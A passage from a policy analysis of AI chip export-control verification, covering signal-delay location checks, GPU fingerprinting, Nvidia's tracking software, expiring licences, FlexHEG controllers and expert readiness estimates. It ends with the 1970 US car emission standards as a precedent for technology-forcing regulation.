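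Some chips will stop responding for innocent reasons, such as faults. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, where staff replaced about 0.45% a year because of faults. At that rate, about 450 chips in a fleet of 100,000 would need replacing each year. A thief could pass off a few stolen chips as broken, but not the 2,400 that went missing in the Malaysian case.

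### Readiness and cost

Delay-based verification is further along than most proposed chip security features. Transformer reported that the demonstration on Nvidia's H100 chips used landmarks on Google's ordinary cloud service, so a network might not need new machines. Avellar and Grunewald call the prototype rudimentary. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) describes a separate experiment that measured delays to a cloud GPU (the usual kind of AI chip) and checked them against the true location and 11 false ones around the world. The test ruled out nine of the false locations and accepted the true one. The result shows that the arithmetic works over the ordinary internet, but nobody was trying to deceive the test, so it shows little about whether the method would catch smugglers.

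IAPS's 2024 paper estimated that setting up the whole system and running it for several years would cost less than $1 million, well below the later estimate of $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for servers. Its estimate was lower because it assumed that a few dozen landmark servers would be enough. The two estimates are for somewhat different tasks, since a few dozen servers might be enough to rule out China and Russia, while locating chips accurately anywhere in the world could take hundreds. Neither estimate includes the salaries of the people who would investigate alarms, which could easily exceed the cost of the servers.

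Avellar and Grunewald compare ten ways of checking on exported chips and think all of them are feasible within about a year. They rate delay-based verification "novel", meaning that nobody yet uses it to verify export controls but existing technology would support it. They rate its effectiveness "high", as they do for on-site inspections and for a scheme in which owners must send randomly chosen chips to an American embassy within a day or two. Of these three, they consider only delay-based verification not invasive.

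They also acknowledge that the method can be evaded. An adversary might slow the replies down, speed them up or take control of a landmark. They judge a method's effectiveness by whether it makes cheating more expensive. That is a reasonable standard for export controls, but it makes their "high" rating a forecast about smugglers' costs, which nobody has measured. The rating may well be right, but Grunewald also works for IAPS, which has promoted the method since 2024.

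### Identifying the chip by its flaws

Signal timing can't verify a chip's location if someone has extracted its key, because they could leave a decoy near the landmark to answer the challenges and move the real chip anywhere. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) proposes identifying the chip by small manufacturing differences instead, which would leave no stored secret to steal.

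In this method, many processing units on a chip race to add one to a shared counter at almost the same moment, and each records the number it finds there. The order in which they finish differs slightly from chip to chip, so the recorded numbers work as a fingerprint. The verifier sends a starting number, called a seed, that changes the details of the race, so the owner can't record one answer and replay it. The manufacturer would run the test with many seeds before selling the chip and keep the results. Later, a landmark would send one of those seeds, compare the answer with the record and time the reply.

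Tee and Happel tried this on 24 rented Nvidia H200s, running each of two seeds ten times per chip, for 480 runs in total. They used eight of every ten runs as the factory record and tested whether the other two matched the right chip. Matching a single run identified the correct chip 98.8% of the time. Taking the better match of two runs identified it every time, though the 95% confidence interval allows an error rate of up to 1.5%. Another test, on eight chips with 16 seeds, confirmed that different seeds give clearly different fingerprints.

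This is a good result for a first attempt, but it is far from a working system. The researchers compared each fingerprint with 24 candidates, and more chips would mean more near matches. They also did not test whether a fingerprint stays the same after the chip is transported, switched off and on, or run at different temperatures, all of which will happen to a chip that a factory registers and then ships abroad.

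Running time is a bigger problem. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, more than a hundred times the 26 milliseconds of signal delay between Singapore and Shenzhen. An owner who found a way to run the test 1% faster would save 29 milliseconds, enough to hide the entire distance. Tee and Happel point out this danger but don't report how much the running time varies. They call for repeated attacks by friendly experts, and suggest developing many different fingerprinting tests so that an adversary who beat one would still face others. For now, the fingerprint looks more useful for checking a chip's identity during an inspection than for measuring its distance.

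The alternative is to protect the key better. If that requires new chips, it would probably add at least two years, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025).

### Opportunists, organised networks and states

How much these weaknesses matter depends on who is exploiting them. An opportunistic reseller or market trader who sells a few chips for a quick profit is unlikely to have the equipment or knowledge to fake a timed reply, so his chips will respond late or stop responding. He may have dissolved his company by then, but BIS would know within weeks, rather than years, which buyer's chips had gone missing, and exporters could refuse the next order. The check would limit him to roughly one shipment, which is a big gain if he sells a handful of chips at a time and a smaller one if the first shipment is 10,000 chips.

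Organised networks have money and time, but they want to stay hidden. IAPS thinks the check would probably deter them, because they would have to keep every chip's false location plausible for as long as it was running. Deceiving a visiting inspector, by comparison, takes a day's work. A registry would make false locations harder to maintain, since the networks would have to register the chips fairly close to where they really were.

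If the prosecutors are right, the Super Micro case involved a network of this kind. In March 2026 they charged a co-founder of the server maker and two other men with conspiring to smuggle Nvidia-based servers to China. Vucense's *Supermicro $2.5B NVIDIA Chip Smuggling* (2026), an article on a small technology site, puts the value at $2.5 billion and says the case is in the Southern District of New York. According to Avellar and Grunewald's account of the indictment, the real machines had already gone to China when inspectors came, and the men showed them non-working copies with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's law firm.

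These are allegations, but they are a reason not to treat physical inspection as the reliable method that location checks have to match. A dummy server has no working chip and no secret key, so it couldn't have signed a landmark's challenge, and the real servers in China would have answered too slowly. The timed check would probably have caught what the inspectors allegedly missed. In other cases an inspector would catch what the timed check missed, by opening a machine and finding that something other than the original chip is using the key to answer. Avellar and Grunewald suggest combining the two, with inspectors first checking serial numbers and then asking a powered-on chip to prove its identity.

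Inspections also depend on customers letting inspectors in. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer under investigation over suspected smuggling, had blocked some of Nvidia's attempts to inspect shipments (The Korea Times, *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*, 2026). Nvidia's general counsel responded by putting Megaspeed on a list of customers Nvidia won't sell to. Huang said Nvidia had found no proof of smuggling by Megaspeed, which denies wrongdoing.

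States are the hardest case, because a government that doesn't mind being caught can spend heavily on faking replies, and a failed check won't recover chips it already has. IAPS concedes that even the best timing methods won't always work against such an adversary, though they would make an illicit data centre more expensive to run. But a state that can't buy chips openly usually needs somebody abroad to buy them, and that person can go to prison. The check threatens the intermediary more than the state, so it could still raise the price of smuggled chips or cut the supply, but it would not stop a state willing to pay its intermediaries enough.

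### Nvidia's software and the prospect of a mandate

Nvidia has gone from opposing a tracking requirement to imposing one of its own. The threat of legislation may have prompted the change, and the dates are consistent with that. Senator Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act on 9 May 2025, and Nvidia released its tracking software that December. In March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill unanimously, and in May Nvidia made the software, now called Fleet Intelligence, generally available. Early in November, Nvidia reportedly began to require it of cloud companies in Southeast Asia that wanted official partner status, which brings preferred access to chips (Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*). On 30 November it extended the requirement to "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out AI computing, everywhere outside the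 United States.

Nvidia's software is a small open-source program that customers install on their servers to collect readings on temperature, power use and location. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, judged the original version unlikely to do much against smuggling because operators could decline to use it. Nvidia can now require its use, but only from companies that want something from Nvidia. Huang told senators that the smuggled machines come from "our customers' customers' customer", and a buyer that far down the chain doesn't have to accept Nvidia's terms.

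Accounts differ on what Nvidia can see. Jacobs describes the data flowing into Nvidia's cloud platform, but TechCrunch, as quoted by Korea JoongAng Daily, reported that the software doesn't send data directly to Nvidia and can't identify smuggled chips on its own. The cryptographic proof of identity works only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). The older H100s, which vendors were selling openly in Shenzhen, seem to be covered only by readings that the customer's own server reports. Nvidia says that the tool covers more than 100,000 chips. CNAS estimated that smugglers took about that many into China in 2024, with a range from tens of thousands to a million, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025). Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá a las nubes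 de IA fuera de Estados Unidos verificar* (2026) notes that Nvidia hasn't disclosed when the new requirement starts, which generations it applies to or what happens to companies that refuse.

It is also not obvious that the bill brought the technology forward. The idea of checking a server's location by signal delay was published nine years before the bill, and according to AI Frontiers, Nvidia had acknowledged by May 2025 that a system to transmit location data was feasible. Much of what the software does is also useful apart from tracking location, since it helps data centres find overheating chips and avoid power spikes. Nvidia might have released it in December 2025 even if Congress had never considered chip tracking.

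Congressional scrutiny is a more obvious rival explanation for the November requirement. Huang had been having an affair with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive whom American intelligence officials reportedly suspect of ties to Chinese intelligence. He told senators that he did not believe she was a spy. He resigned as chief executive on 12 November 2026 and returned on the 23rd. Nvidia announced the requirement a week later, on the eve of his questioning by Congress, and The Korea Times' *Nvidia adds AI chip tracking, security chiefs ahead of Huang's hearings* presents it as a response to lawmakers' scrutiny. New Commerce Department rules on remote access had also come into force on 19 November, and Nvidia promised in the same announcement to apply them worldwide.

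The scandal can't be the only cause, because the Southeast Asian requirement came before Huang's resignation. But American and Singaporean authorities had by then been investigating Megaspeed for more than a year, so the requirement may have been a response more to the investigations than to the bill. Some kind of political pressure very probably made an optional tool compulsory, but it is hard to say how much of the pressure came from the Chip Security Act. A comparison with AMD, which faced the same bill without the same scandal, would help separate the causes.

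At most, the bill sped up deployment of something engineers already knew how to build. Protecting the key from someone with physical access to the chip is harder, and the software, inspections and new executives that Nvidia announced in November do nothing to solve that problem.

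## Tamper-resistant and workload-checking chips that have not been built

A location check can reveal that a chip has probably gone missing, but it doesn't stop the chip from working. More ambitious proposals would make a chip stop when its permission runs out, or make it report what it computes. Some of the parts are already in chips on sale, but nobody has demonstrated a version of either feature that a determined owner couldn't remove. A law requiring one now would therefore be technology forcing in the full sense.

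### Licences that expire

Under offline licensing, a chip works only while it holds a valid licence, a short digital message signed by the manufacturer or a regulator. The licence names the chip and allows it a period of time or an amount of computation. The chip checks the signature against a public key stored inside it, so nobody without the matching secret key can write a valid one. It counts down the allowance, and at zero it slows or stops until the owner supplies a new licence. The owner can bring the licence in on a drive, so the method also works in data centres cut off from outside networks.

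CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), one of the first detailed proposals, called for a hardened security module on every high-performance data-centre chip. The module would stop the chip from working if its firmware was out of date or a required licence had lapsed. This would hurt smugglers more than a location check would, because a buyer in Shenzhen would pay much less for a chip that might stop working within months.

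However, the regulator has to know which renewals to refuse. If it keeps renewing licences for a Malaysian shell company whose chips are really in China, the licences do not stop smuggling. CNAS accepts that the system needs a way to track who owns each chip. A three-month licence gives a smuggler up to three months of use, but with a one-week licence, a fault at the licensing office could halt lawful data centres within days.

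Commercial products already do something similar. Intel sells a service, Intel On Demand, that unlocks processor features. A 2024 RAND report, as summarised by Ansari, compared it to a scheme in which an unlicensed AI chip would fall to 1% of its normal performance. Nvidia's H100 has secret keys fixed in the chip at manufacture and checks at start-up that its firmware is genuine. In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024), James Petrie argued that a firmware update could give existing chips a minimal version within a year, if they had three fairly common security features. He accepted that it would be open to physical attack, but thought such attacks would be hard to carry out on thousands of chips.

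Petrie has also designed a sturdier version, in which thousands of small security blocks each control some essential part of the chip, so that defeating one block achieves little. Petrie estimates that each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so ten thousand blocks would need at most 400 million, or half a percent of the H100's 80 billion. Ansari thinks, based on experience with bank cards and payment terminals, that 40,000 is too few for a block that must resist physical interference. Nobody has manufactured the design, so neither view has been tested on a real chip.

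### Chips that report what they compute

Rules on AI often depend on how much computation a developer used. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a systemic risk. Regulators rely on the developer's own figure, and Ansari finds that none has an independent technical way to check it, which workload verification would provide.

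The simplest way to check a chip's workload is to count its operations. The H100 already has counters that do this, but Nvidia built them for debugging, and Ansari considers them the weakest option against a dishonest owner because firmware can access them. A stronger method uses a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a processor that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or change. For instance, the chip could then prove, without revealing the model, that a training run stayed under a limit.

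The H100 has such an area, but according to Ansari it doesn't yet work across several chips at once, and large training runs link thousands. Nvidia also designed it for cloud computing, where the operator has a business reason to keep customers' data safe, but under a mandate the operator may be the one trying to defeat it. The RAND report warned that the H100's existing protections do not defend the chip's operation from physical attack.

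Another approach relies less on the chip. While training a model, the developer periodically saves snapshots of it and records a short digital fingerprint of each. An inspector later picks some segments of the training, repeats the computation on other machines and checks that the results match. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart say it would be difficult to set up a data centre that rival governments would both trust for these checks. Ansari says the existing methods are not provably secure.

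Even an accurate record covers only the work that the developer declares, so the inspector also has to account for the remaining time on the chips. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips, or 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, and the inspector confirms how it used 6.5 million of them. The unconfirmed 700,000 chip-hours would be enough to run about 970 chips all month on undeclared work. Whether that matters depends on the limit and on how many other data centres have similar gaps.

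The count may also become less useful over time. Adapting an existing model typically takes less than 1% of the computation used to train it, so a developer could add a dangerous ability without coming near a threshold. A feature that takes years to get into hardware could therefore count computation accurately but be a poor guide to which models are dangerous.

### A controller whose rules can change

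The flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, is partly an answer to this problem. The *flex HEGs memo* (July 2024) sets two requirements. First, there must be no technically viable way to bypass the check without permanently disabling the chip, even through highly sophisticated tampering. Second, decision-makers must be able to change the rules without changing the hardware.

The mechanism would add a "guarantee processor" next to the AI chip and seal both in a protective enclosure. All instructions and data to and from the AI chip would pass through this processor. It could count operations, record fingerprints of training data, require a licence or restrict which other chips the AI chip works with. If someone broke into the enclosure, the device would erase its secret keys and might also destroy the chip.

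The FlexHEG researchers recommend building on two existing open-source designs for small security processors, OpenTitan and Caliptra, but the complete device does not exist. Its enclosure would have to be strong enough to resist tampering, and nobody has published how much performance the chip would lose if all its traffic went through a second processor. Governments would also need to trust that neither the manufacturer nor a rival state had hidden a backdoor in the device.

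By August 2024 the aim had become more modest. In *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) were confident that some variant was technically feasible, but said that early versions "may need to compromise on security" and on how sophisticated the rules could be. They thought a high standard of physical security could take several years. This is a reasonable engineering plan, but the researchers expect tamper resistance, which the memo had called essential, to arrive last.

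Flexibility also creates a political problem, because the buyer of a chip with changeable rules doesn't know what the rules will be next year. Petrie and colleagues suggest that licences should need approval from all, or a majority, of a set group of governments. Ansari rates such shared control as speculative, because it has no prototype and nobody has settled what happens when one of the governments doesn't respond.

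### How experts rated readiness

CNAS estimated in January 2024 that leading firms could take between 18 months and four years to add adequate hardware security. That August, a workshop of hardware-security, machine-learning and policy researchers produced *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, which focuses on open research questions, including tampering by states, privacy and cost. Scher and Thiergart gave each mechanism a grade and a number of years. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper led by RAND researchers, draws on 18 expert interviews to assess six ways of checking that states keep an agreement. One uses features on the chip, two use devices attached to it, and three rely on people, such as whistleblowers. Ansari's four-point scale followed in April 2026.

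| Mechanism | CNAS, January 2024 | Scher and Thiergart, November 2024 | Baker and colleagues, July 2025 | Ansari, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licence added by firmware update | Early versions possible in the short term | Medium, 1–3 years; "very unlikely" to be secure against states | Outside the six layers | Near-term if it builds on commercial security features |
| Licence enforced by hardened hardware | 18 months to 4 years | Medium, 1–5 years (for tamper-proof chips) | Outside the six layers | Requires R&D |
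| Workload reports from a sealed area of the chip | 18 months to 4 years | Medium, 1–4 years | Unsolved technical problems, severe security challenges | Requires R&D |
| FlexHEG | Predates the proposal | Medium, 2–5 years | Technical, logistical and security challenges, but could suit existing chips | Requires R&D |

The ratings differ less than they appear to, because FlexHEG could easily fit both. Scher and Thiergart use "medium" for a mechanism that needs some innovation, which fewer than 200 experts could probably achieve in a year. Ansari uses "requires R&D" for a mechanism that is plausible but has no working prototype.

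The time estimates rest on different assumptions. Scher and Thiergart assume political will similar to America's after the attacks of 11 September 2001. They call their assumptions very optimistic and say they have low confidence in most of the figures. The CNAS estimate of 18 months to four years covers only development, and Ansari cites the same authors for a further four years before the chips are widespread enough. Petrie's one-year estimate for firmware licences is for a version that a capable attacker could defeat. Ansari took the more cautious view wherever his sources disagreed, which lowers his ratings.

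Their agreement is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the same few people wrote much of this literature. Onni Aarne worked on both the CNAS report and FlexHEG. Petrie worked on FlexHEG and the workshop report, and Gabriel Kulp worked on the workshop report and both RAND studies. Ansari based his ratings on his own reading of this work. Such overlap is normal in a small field, but any blind spot the group shares would probably affect all the ratings.

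All of these ratings are expert judgements rather than test results. According to Ansari, nobody has manufactured a FlexHEG or Petrie's security blocks, let alone paid skilled people to attack them. CNAS recommended a public prize for finding weaknesses in the security features of existing chips, which would be a cheap way to start. CNAS's shorter estimate of 18 months ran out in July 2025 without a finished product. Advocates of a mandate can argue that chipmakers lacked a deadline, since CNAS assumed that leading firms would make a serious effort. Sceptics can say that the problem is harder than CNAS thought. Until someone makes a serious attempt to build such a chip, the evidence fits both explanations.

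### When a state has the chips

As with location checks, tampering by states is the hardest to prevent. A company that tampers with its chips risks prosecution, being reported by its employees and being refused more chips. A state can work in its own laboratories for years, control who enters them, and recruit people who know how the chips work. A state with 10,000 chips could also destroy 100 while learning to defeat the mechanism and lose 1% of its supply.

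Ansari thinks that existing techniques, properly used, could in principle stop most commercial evasion. He expects that a state could defeat the protection on one chip, but thinks repeating the work on thousands is economically implausible. He worries more about a state planting a weakness during design or manufacture, because every chip in the production run would then have it. Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems of on-chip features. China would likewise have reason to distrust a controller designed in the United States.

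How much tamper protection a chip needs depends on whether the state wants to hide what it is doing. CNAS distinguishes minimally, covertly and openly adversarial settings. A state that cheats covertly on an agreement has to avoid leaving traces, so a seal that shows interference can be enough if inspectors visit occasionally. Such a seal would not deter a state that has openly broken the rules. Scher and Thiergart rate tamper-evident chips "high", meaning they see no major technological hurdles, but rate chips that disable themselves when tampered with only "medium".

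### Raising the cost of evasion

The usual reply, as with location checks, is that a mechanism only has to make evasion more expensive than it is worth. For export controls this is a good argument, as long as the attacker has to do the work again for each chip. The average cost can be written as:

cost per chip = one-off cost of finding a method ÷ number of chips + cost of repeating it on each chip

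Suppose, for illustration, that finding a way to defeat a chip's security costs $50 million and using it costs $20,000 a chip in labour and ruined parts. For 10,000 chips, the average cost is $25,000, at least half the $36,000 to $50,000 a chip implied by the Action Fund's smuggling estimate. Many smugglers would give up. But if the method exploits a single flaw that works on every chip at almost no extra cost, the average falls to about $5,000 for 10,000 chips and $500 for 100,000. A mandate for one standard mechanism makes this worse by giving the attacker more chips to spread the cost over.

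Manufacturers usually give each chip its own secret key, so extracting one key frees only that chip. The module that CNAS proposes could also force owners to install a fix when someone finds a flaw in the firmware. But a forced update does nothing about a breach that the defenders haven't noticed, and it often can't repair a flaw in the hardware. Anyone who stole the secret key that signs the licences could still license every chip in the fleet.

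The argument also fails if the government has relaxed other controls because it trusts the device. The rewards CNAS proposes for chipmakers could include easier sales to lower-risk customers in China. If the security feature then failed, China would have chips it couldn't otherwise have bought, and the mechanism would have done more harm than good. The workshop researchers say governments might need extremely high confidence before rolling back export controls, and would probably still want several layers of defence.

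A treaty leaves even less room for failure. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, see FlexHEG's most distinctive advantages in international governance. Suppose two rival states agree not to train models above a certain size, each trusting the devices in the other's data centres. While catching half of all smuggled chips would be a success, missing one secret training run could defeat the treaty's purpose. The state that kept its word might then be worse off than with no treaty, because it would have stopped competing.

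Baker and colleagues answer this with redundancy. They think any one of their six layers could verify compliance if fully implemented, and that the layers are largely independent. If three independent layers each missed a violation 30% of the time, all three would miss it only 2.7% of the time. But if a state could defeat all three because it controls the building, the figure would be close to 30%. Whistleblowers and interviews are useful because they fail for different reasons than hardware does. They also need relatively little preparation, though nobody knows how well they would work. By contrast, Baker and colleagues expect states to be able to get around the on-chip and attached devices until research advances substantially.

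### Chips already sold

A requirement for new chips would not affect the millions already in use. Firmware updates could add licences to some of these, but the owner has to install the update, which a smuggler won't do. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an American case in which a network smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. A new rule would not cover any of those chips that reached their buyers.

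Another option is to fit a separate device to existing chips. Scher and Thiergart estimate that a FlexHEG of this kind would take one to two years to develop, plus a year for mass production and installation. Baker and colleagues also think some devices could be attached to insecure chips, but warn that relying on on-chip features may mean replacing those chips. Installers would first have to find the chips and then get physical access to them. States might provide that access under a treaty, but under export controls, the owners who granted it would mostly be those who weren't smuggling chips.

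A controller in data-centre chips would not affect AI that runs on other hardware. Gomes wants to use FlexHEG-style checks to make it safer to release models that anyone can download, but he notes that people can already run smaller versions of these models on consumer hardware.

Older chips matter less as faster ones replace them, but chips with the new feature can start replacing them only once manufacturers begin fitting it. Four years for deployment plus 18 months to four years for development comes to five and a half to eight years. If work began in January 2027, the features would be widespread between mid-2032 and the start of 2035. Ansari warns that mandates work only while a few companies in allied countries make nearly all advanced chips, and that the leverage this gives could weaken by about 2032 on a pessimistic view or 2036 on an optimistic one.

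The warning is in tension with his advice to lawmakers. He tells them to fund research and not to "legislate the outcome prematurely", arguing that unenforceable rules damage the regulator's credibility. Funding could produce a good design, but it wouldn't make chipmakers put the design in their products, and the four years it takes to replace existing chips can't start until they do.

CNAS proposes a compromise in which the law would require the features in the most powerful chips without obliging the government to use them immediately. Older chips would start being replaced early, and the decision about licences or treaties could wait. But such a deadline can ensure only that a chip has a security module, not that the module is strong. A regulator can easily check that one is present, and a chipmaker in a hurry has every reason to fit the cheapest that passes. If the modules turned out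 to be weak, data centres would fill up with chips that later rules couldn't rely on, and those would have to be replaced too.

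## The 1970 car emission standards and the catalytic converter

Supporters of technology forcing usually start with car exhaust. In 1970 Congress set limits that no car on sale could meet. In the 1975 model year almost every carmaker began fitting catalytic converters, canisters in the exhaust system whose metal coating turns pollutants into less harmful gases. But carmakers met the limits five or six years late, and Congress loosened one of them in the meantime.

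### What Congress demanded

An earlier federal law, passed in 1965, let the government set only emission limits that were already feasible. In *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), the D.C. Circuit quoted a cabinet secretary's 1967 complaint that the state of the art tended to "meander along" until regulation gave it a pull. California had also begun by requiring a device only after several developers had shown that theirs worked at a reasonable cost. *Linking Induced Technological Change, Competitiveness and Environmental Regulation* (Lee, Veloso and Hounshell, 2007) notes that carmakers voluntarily fitted one simple device to cars sold in California in 1961 but did little to develop others. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the four largest carmakers, accusing them of conspiring to delay emission controls, and the companies settled.

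Congress changed its approach with a law enacted on 31 December 1970, which required cars of the 1975 model year to emit at least 90% less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons (mostly unburned fuel) than the rules allowed for 1970 models. Nitrogen oxides had to fall by 90% from their 1971 level by 1976. A car had to stay within the limits for 50,000 miles, which the law treated as its useful life. The law set a performance standard and did not require carmakers to fit converters.

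The limits changed several times before they took full effect. The table gives them in grams per mile.

| | Hydrocarbons | Carbon monoxide | Nitrogen oxides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars with no controls | 8.7 | 87 | 3.5 |
| Federal limits for 1974 | 3.0 | 28 | 3.1 |
| Limits under the 1970 Act | 0.41, from 1975 | 3.4, from 1975 | 0.4, from 1976 |
| Interim limits for 1975, California | 0.9 | 9.0 | 2.0 |
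| Interim limits for 1975, other states | 1.5 | 15 | 3.1 |
| Limits after the 1977 amendments | 0.41, from 1980 | 3.4, from 1981 | 1.0, from 1981 |

### What carmakers said and what already existed

In 1972 Earnest Starkman, a General Motors vice president, told Congress that if carmakers had to put converters on 1975 models, a "complete stoppage of the entire production" was conceivable. Lee Iacocca, the president of Ford, said that unless the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) suspended the rule, Ford would shut down and 800,000 more people would be out of work. The Cry Wolf Project's *Clean Air Act of 1970* collects industry warnings of this kind. Starkman's fear proved wrong, since carmakers fitted converters in 1975 and production continued. The EPA postponed the limits, so Iacocca's prediction was never properly tested.

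According to an article published by Resilience, the engineer Eugene Houdry had invented a catalytic converter before the Act. Several suppliers, including Engelhard Industries and Universal Oil Products, were working on catalysts for cars. In Japan, Honda was developing an engine that burned fuel cleanly enough to need no converter. Toyo Kogyo, the maker of Mazda cars, met the 1975 limits with a rotary engine that used 15 to 17% more fuel than an ordinary one.

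But nobody had shown that a converter would last. By spring 1972 carmakers and suppliers had given the EPA results from 500 test cars. Only one car had met the 1975 limits, and none had been driven 50,000 miles. A second obstacle was that oil companies added lead to petrol, and lead coats the metal in a converter and stops it working. Carmakers couldn't solve that problem themselves, so the EPA ordered that suitable low-lead petrol be generally available by July 1974.

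The carmakers were therefore right that no proven technology existed in 1972. Their mistake, or their bluff, was about how quickly it could arrive.

### The suspension clause and the two kinds of error

Congress had included a suspension clause, which Senator Howard Baker called a "realistic escape hatch". The EPA could postpone the 1975 limits once, for one year, if four conditions were met. The delay had to be essential to the public interest or public health, the companies had to have made all good-faith efforts to meet the limits, and they had to show that effective technology was not available in time. The fourth condition was that a National Academy of Sciences study and other information had not indicated that the technology was available.

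Five companies applied in spring 1972. William Ruckelshaus, the head of the EPA, refused them all in May, and four of them went to court. With no car that had run for 50,000 miles, his staff had used a forecast:

emissions at 50,000 miles = emissions at 4,000 miles × deterioration factor

The deterioration factor estimated how much dirtier a car would get with age. For Ford's hydrocarbon emissions, the EPA used 0.80, which meant that the cars would get cleaner, while the National Academy of Sciences had used 2.5. A car that emitted 0.3 grams per mile at 4,000 miles would emit 0.24 as it aged with the EPA's factor and pass easily, but with the Academy's it would emit 0.75, nearly twice the limit. The forecast also depended on only one Ford, one Chrysler and a hypothetical General Motors car, for which the EPA had combined GM's engine data with results from converters used mainly on Fords.

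In February 1973 the court sent the decision back to the EPA. The court rejected the carmakers' claim that "available" meant available on the day they applied, because engineers could keep improving a device during the two years before production. The EPA could rely on a prediction, but it had to show that its method was reliable, and the judges thought it had not.

In the most influential part of the ruling, the court compared two possible mistakes. The EPA might refuse a delay and find in 1975 that the industry couldn't comply, or it might grant a delay and learn later that the industry could have complied. George Allen, an EPA official, had argued that refusing was safer, because the agency could relax the limits later but could not easily withdraw a delay that companies had relied on.

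The court disagreed. It reasoned that if one large carmaker failed to meet the limits in 1974, the government would probably relax them to a level the weakest company could reach. A company that had already built its factories around the strict limits would then be at a disadvantage, selling cars that cost more and drove worse than its rivals'. The court also noted that jobs would suffer if production fell, and that buyers put off by the new models might keep older, dirtier cars for longer. The harm from a year's delay looked small by comparison, because the Academy estimated that it would have little effect on total emissions.

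The judges gave no numbers, but suppose that wrongly refusing a delay does four times as much harm as wrongly granting one. The agency should then refuse only when it is more than 80% sure that the technology will be ready.

The court did not fully answer one strong point in Allen's argument, which is that willingness to grant a delay affects the chance that the technology arrives. The court replied that a "safety valve" makes a strict rule easier to defend, and that this one allowed a delay of only one year. That is plausible as long as everybody believes in the one-year limit, but the hydrocarbon standard eventually took effect five years late.

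Chief Judge David Bazelon agreed with the result but not the method. He wrote that he didn't know enough about the engineering to decide whether the EPA's statistics were valid, and that judges should instead make agencies expose their methods to challenge from experts before the agencies decide. Both his approach and the majority's require the agency to explain its forecast in public.

### The interim standards

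Ruckelshaus held two more weeks of hearings and issued a new decision in April 1973, which appears in the Senate Committee on Public Works' *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency* (1973). The technology had improved a great deal in eleven months. Six General Motors cars had now completed 50,000 miles, and at the end three met the 1975 limits and two more came close.

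His staff also replaced the forecast that the court had criticised with one that covered each family of engines and repeated the calculation 250,000 times to allow for random variation between cars and tests. They estimated with 95% confidence that General Motors could meet the limits on at least 93% of its sales, Ford on 55%, American Motors and International Harvester on 26%, and Chrysler on none. The industry-wide figure was 66%, which Ruckelshaus thought too low to satisfy demand for new cars. The court had worried about penalising Ford as the technological leader, but two months later General Motors was well ahead.

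By now Ruckelshaus thought the bigger risk was in manufacturing. The industry would need more than ten million converters in the first year, and nobody had ever mass-produced them. Carmakers had an interest in stressing this risk, so he gave more weight to two suppliers, Walker Manufacturing and W. R. Grace, which shared the concern even though they would lose sales from a delay.

He granted the one-year suspension but set stricter interim limits for California than for the other states. The California limits required converters on all new passenger cars sold there, about a tenth of national sales, or roughly a million cars. The limits for the other states were about half the 1974 levels, and he expected most models to meet them without converters. Every manufacturer would learn to build converters in quantity, and a production fault would affect only a small part of its output. He argued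 that a single, moderately strict national limit would have worked less well because it might have forced the companies least advanced in emission control to use converters while letting the leaders avoid them.

Almost all carmakers introduced converters in the 1975 model year, a much wider adoption than he had expected the national limits to require. They had committed to factories and tooling while the original deadline still applied, so that deadline was probably responsible for much of the adoption, even though the EPA later suspended it.

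### The later delays and the three-way converter

The converters of 1975 were two-way, burning hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide into water and carbon dioxide. Nitrogen oxides need a reaction that removes oxygen instead of adding it. A three-way converter does both, but only if the engine keeps air and fuel very close to an exact balance, which requires a sensor in the exhaust and electronic control of the fuel supply. The National Academies' *State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions* (2006) dates the introduction of the three-way converter to 1981.

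Until then, both Congress and the EPA delayed the limits, according to *Regulatory Background on the U.S. Mobile Source Emission Control Program* by MECA, the trade association of emission-control manufacturers. In 1977 Congress moved the hydrocarbon limit to 1980 and the carbon monoxide and nitrogen oxide limits to 1981. It also raised the nitrogen oxide limit from 0.4 to 1.0 grams per mile, so new cars had to emit about 71% less than uncontrolled cars instead of 89% less.

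The programme took about a decade to reach most of its original goals, but it later went far beyond them. Congress next tightened the limits in 1990, ordering further cuts of 35% in hydrocarbons and 60% in nitrogen oxides by 1994. By the 2000s, the rules required cars to emit 98% less hydrocarbon than an uncontrolled car of 1965.

### Why it worked

Gerard and Lave credit the emission standards' success largely to the EPA's limited power to grant delays. Giovinazzo, a legal scholar, thinks Congress deliberately chose the Clean Air Act's goals, which critics often call unrealistic, to commit itself in advance so that regulators and companies would take the law seriously.

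The 1973 record complicates this account, because the harshest penalty was never credible. In theory the EPA could have stopped the sale of every car that failed the standards, but the D.C. Circuit wrote that the agency would "undoubtedly never" do so, since about one American job in seven depended on car production.

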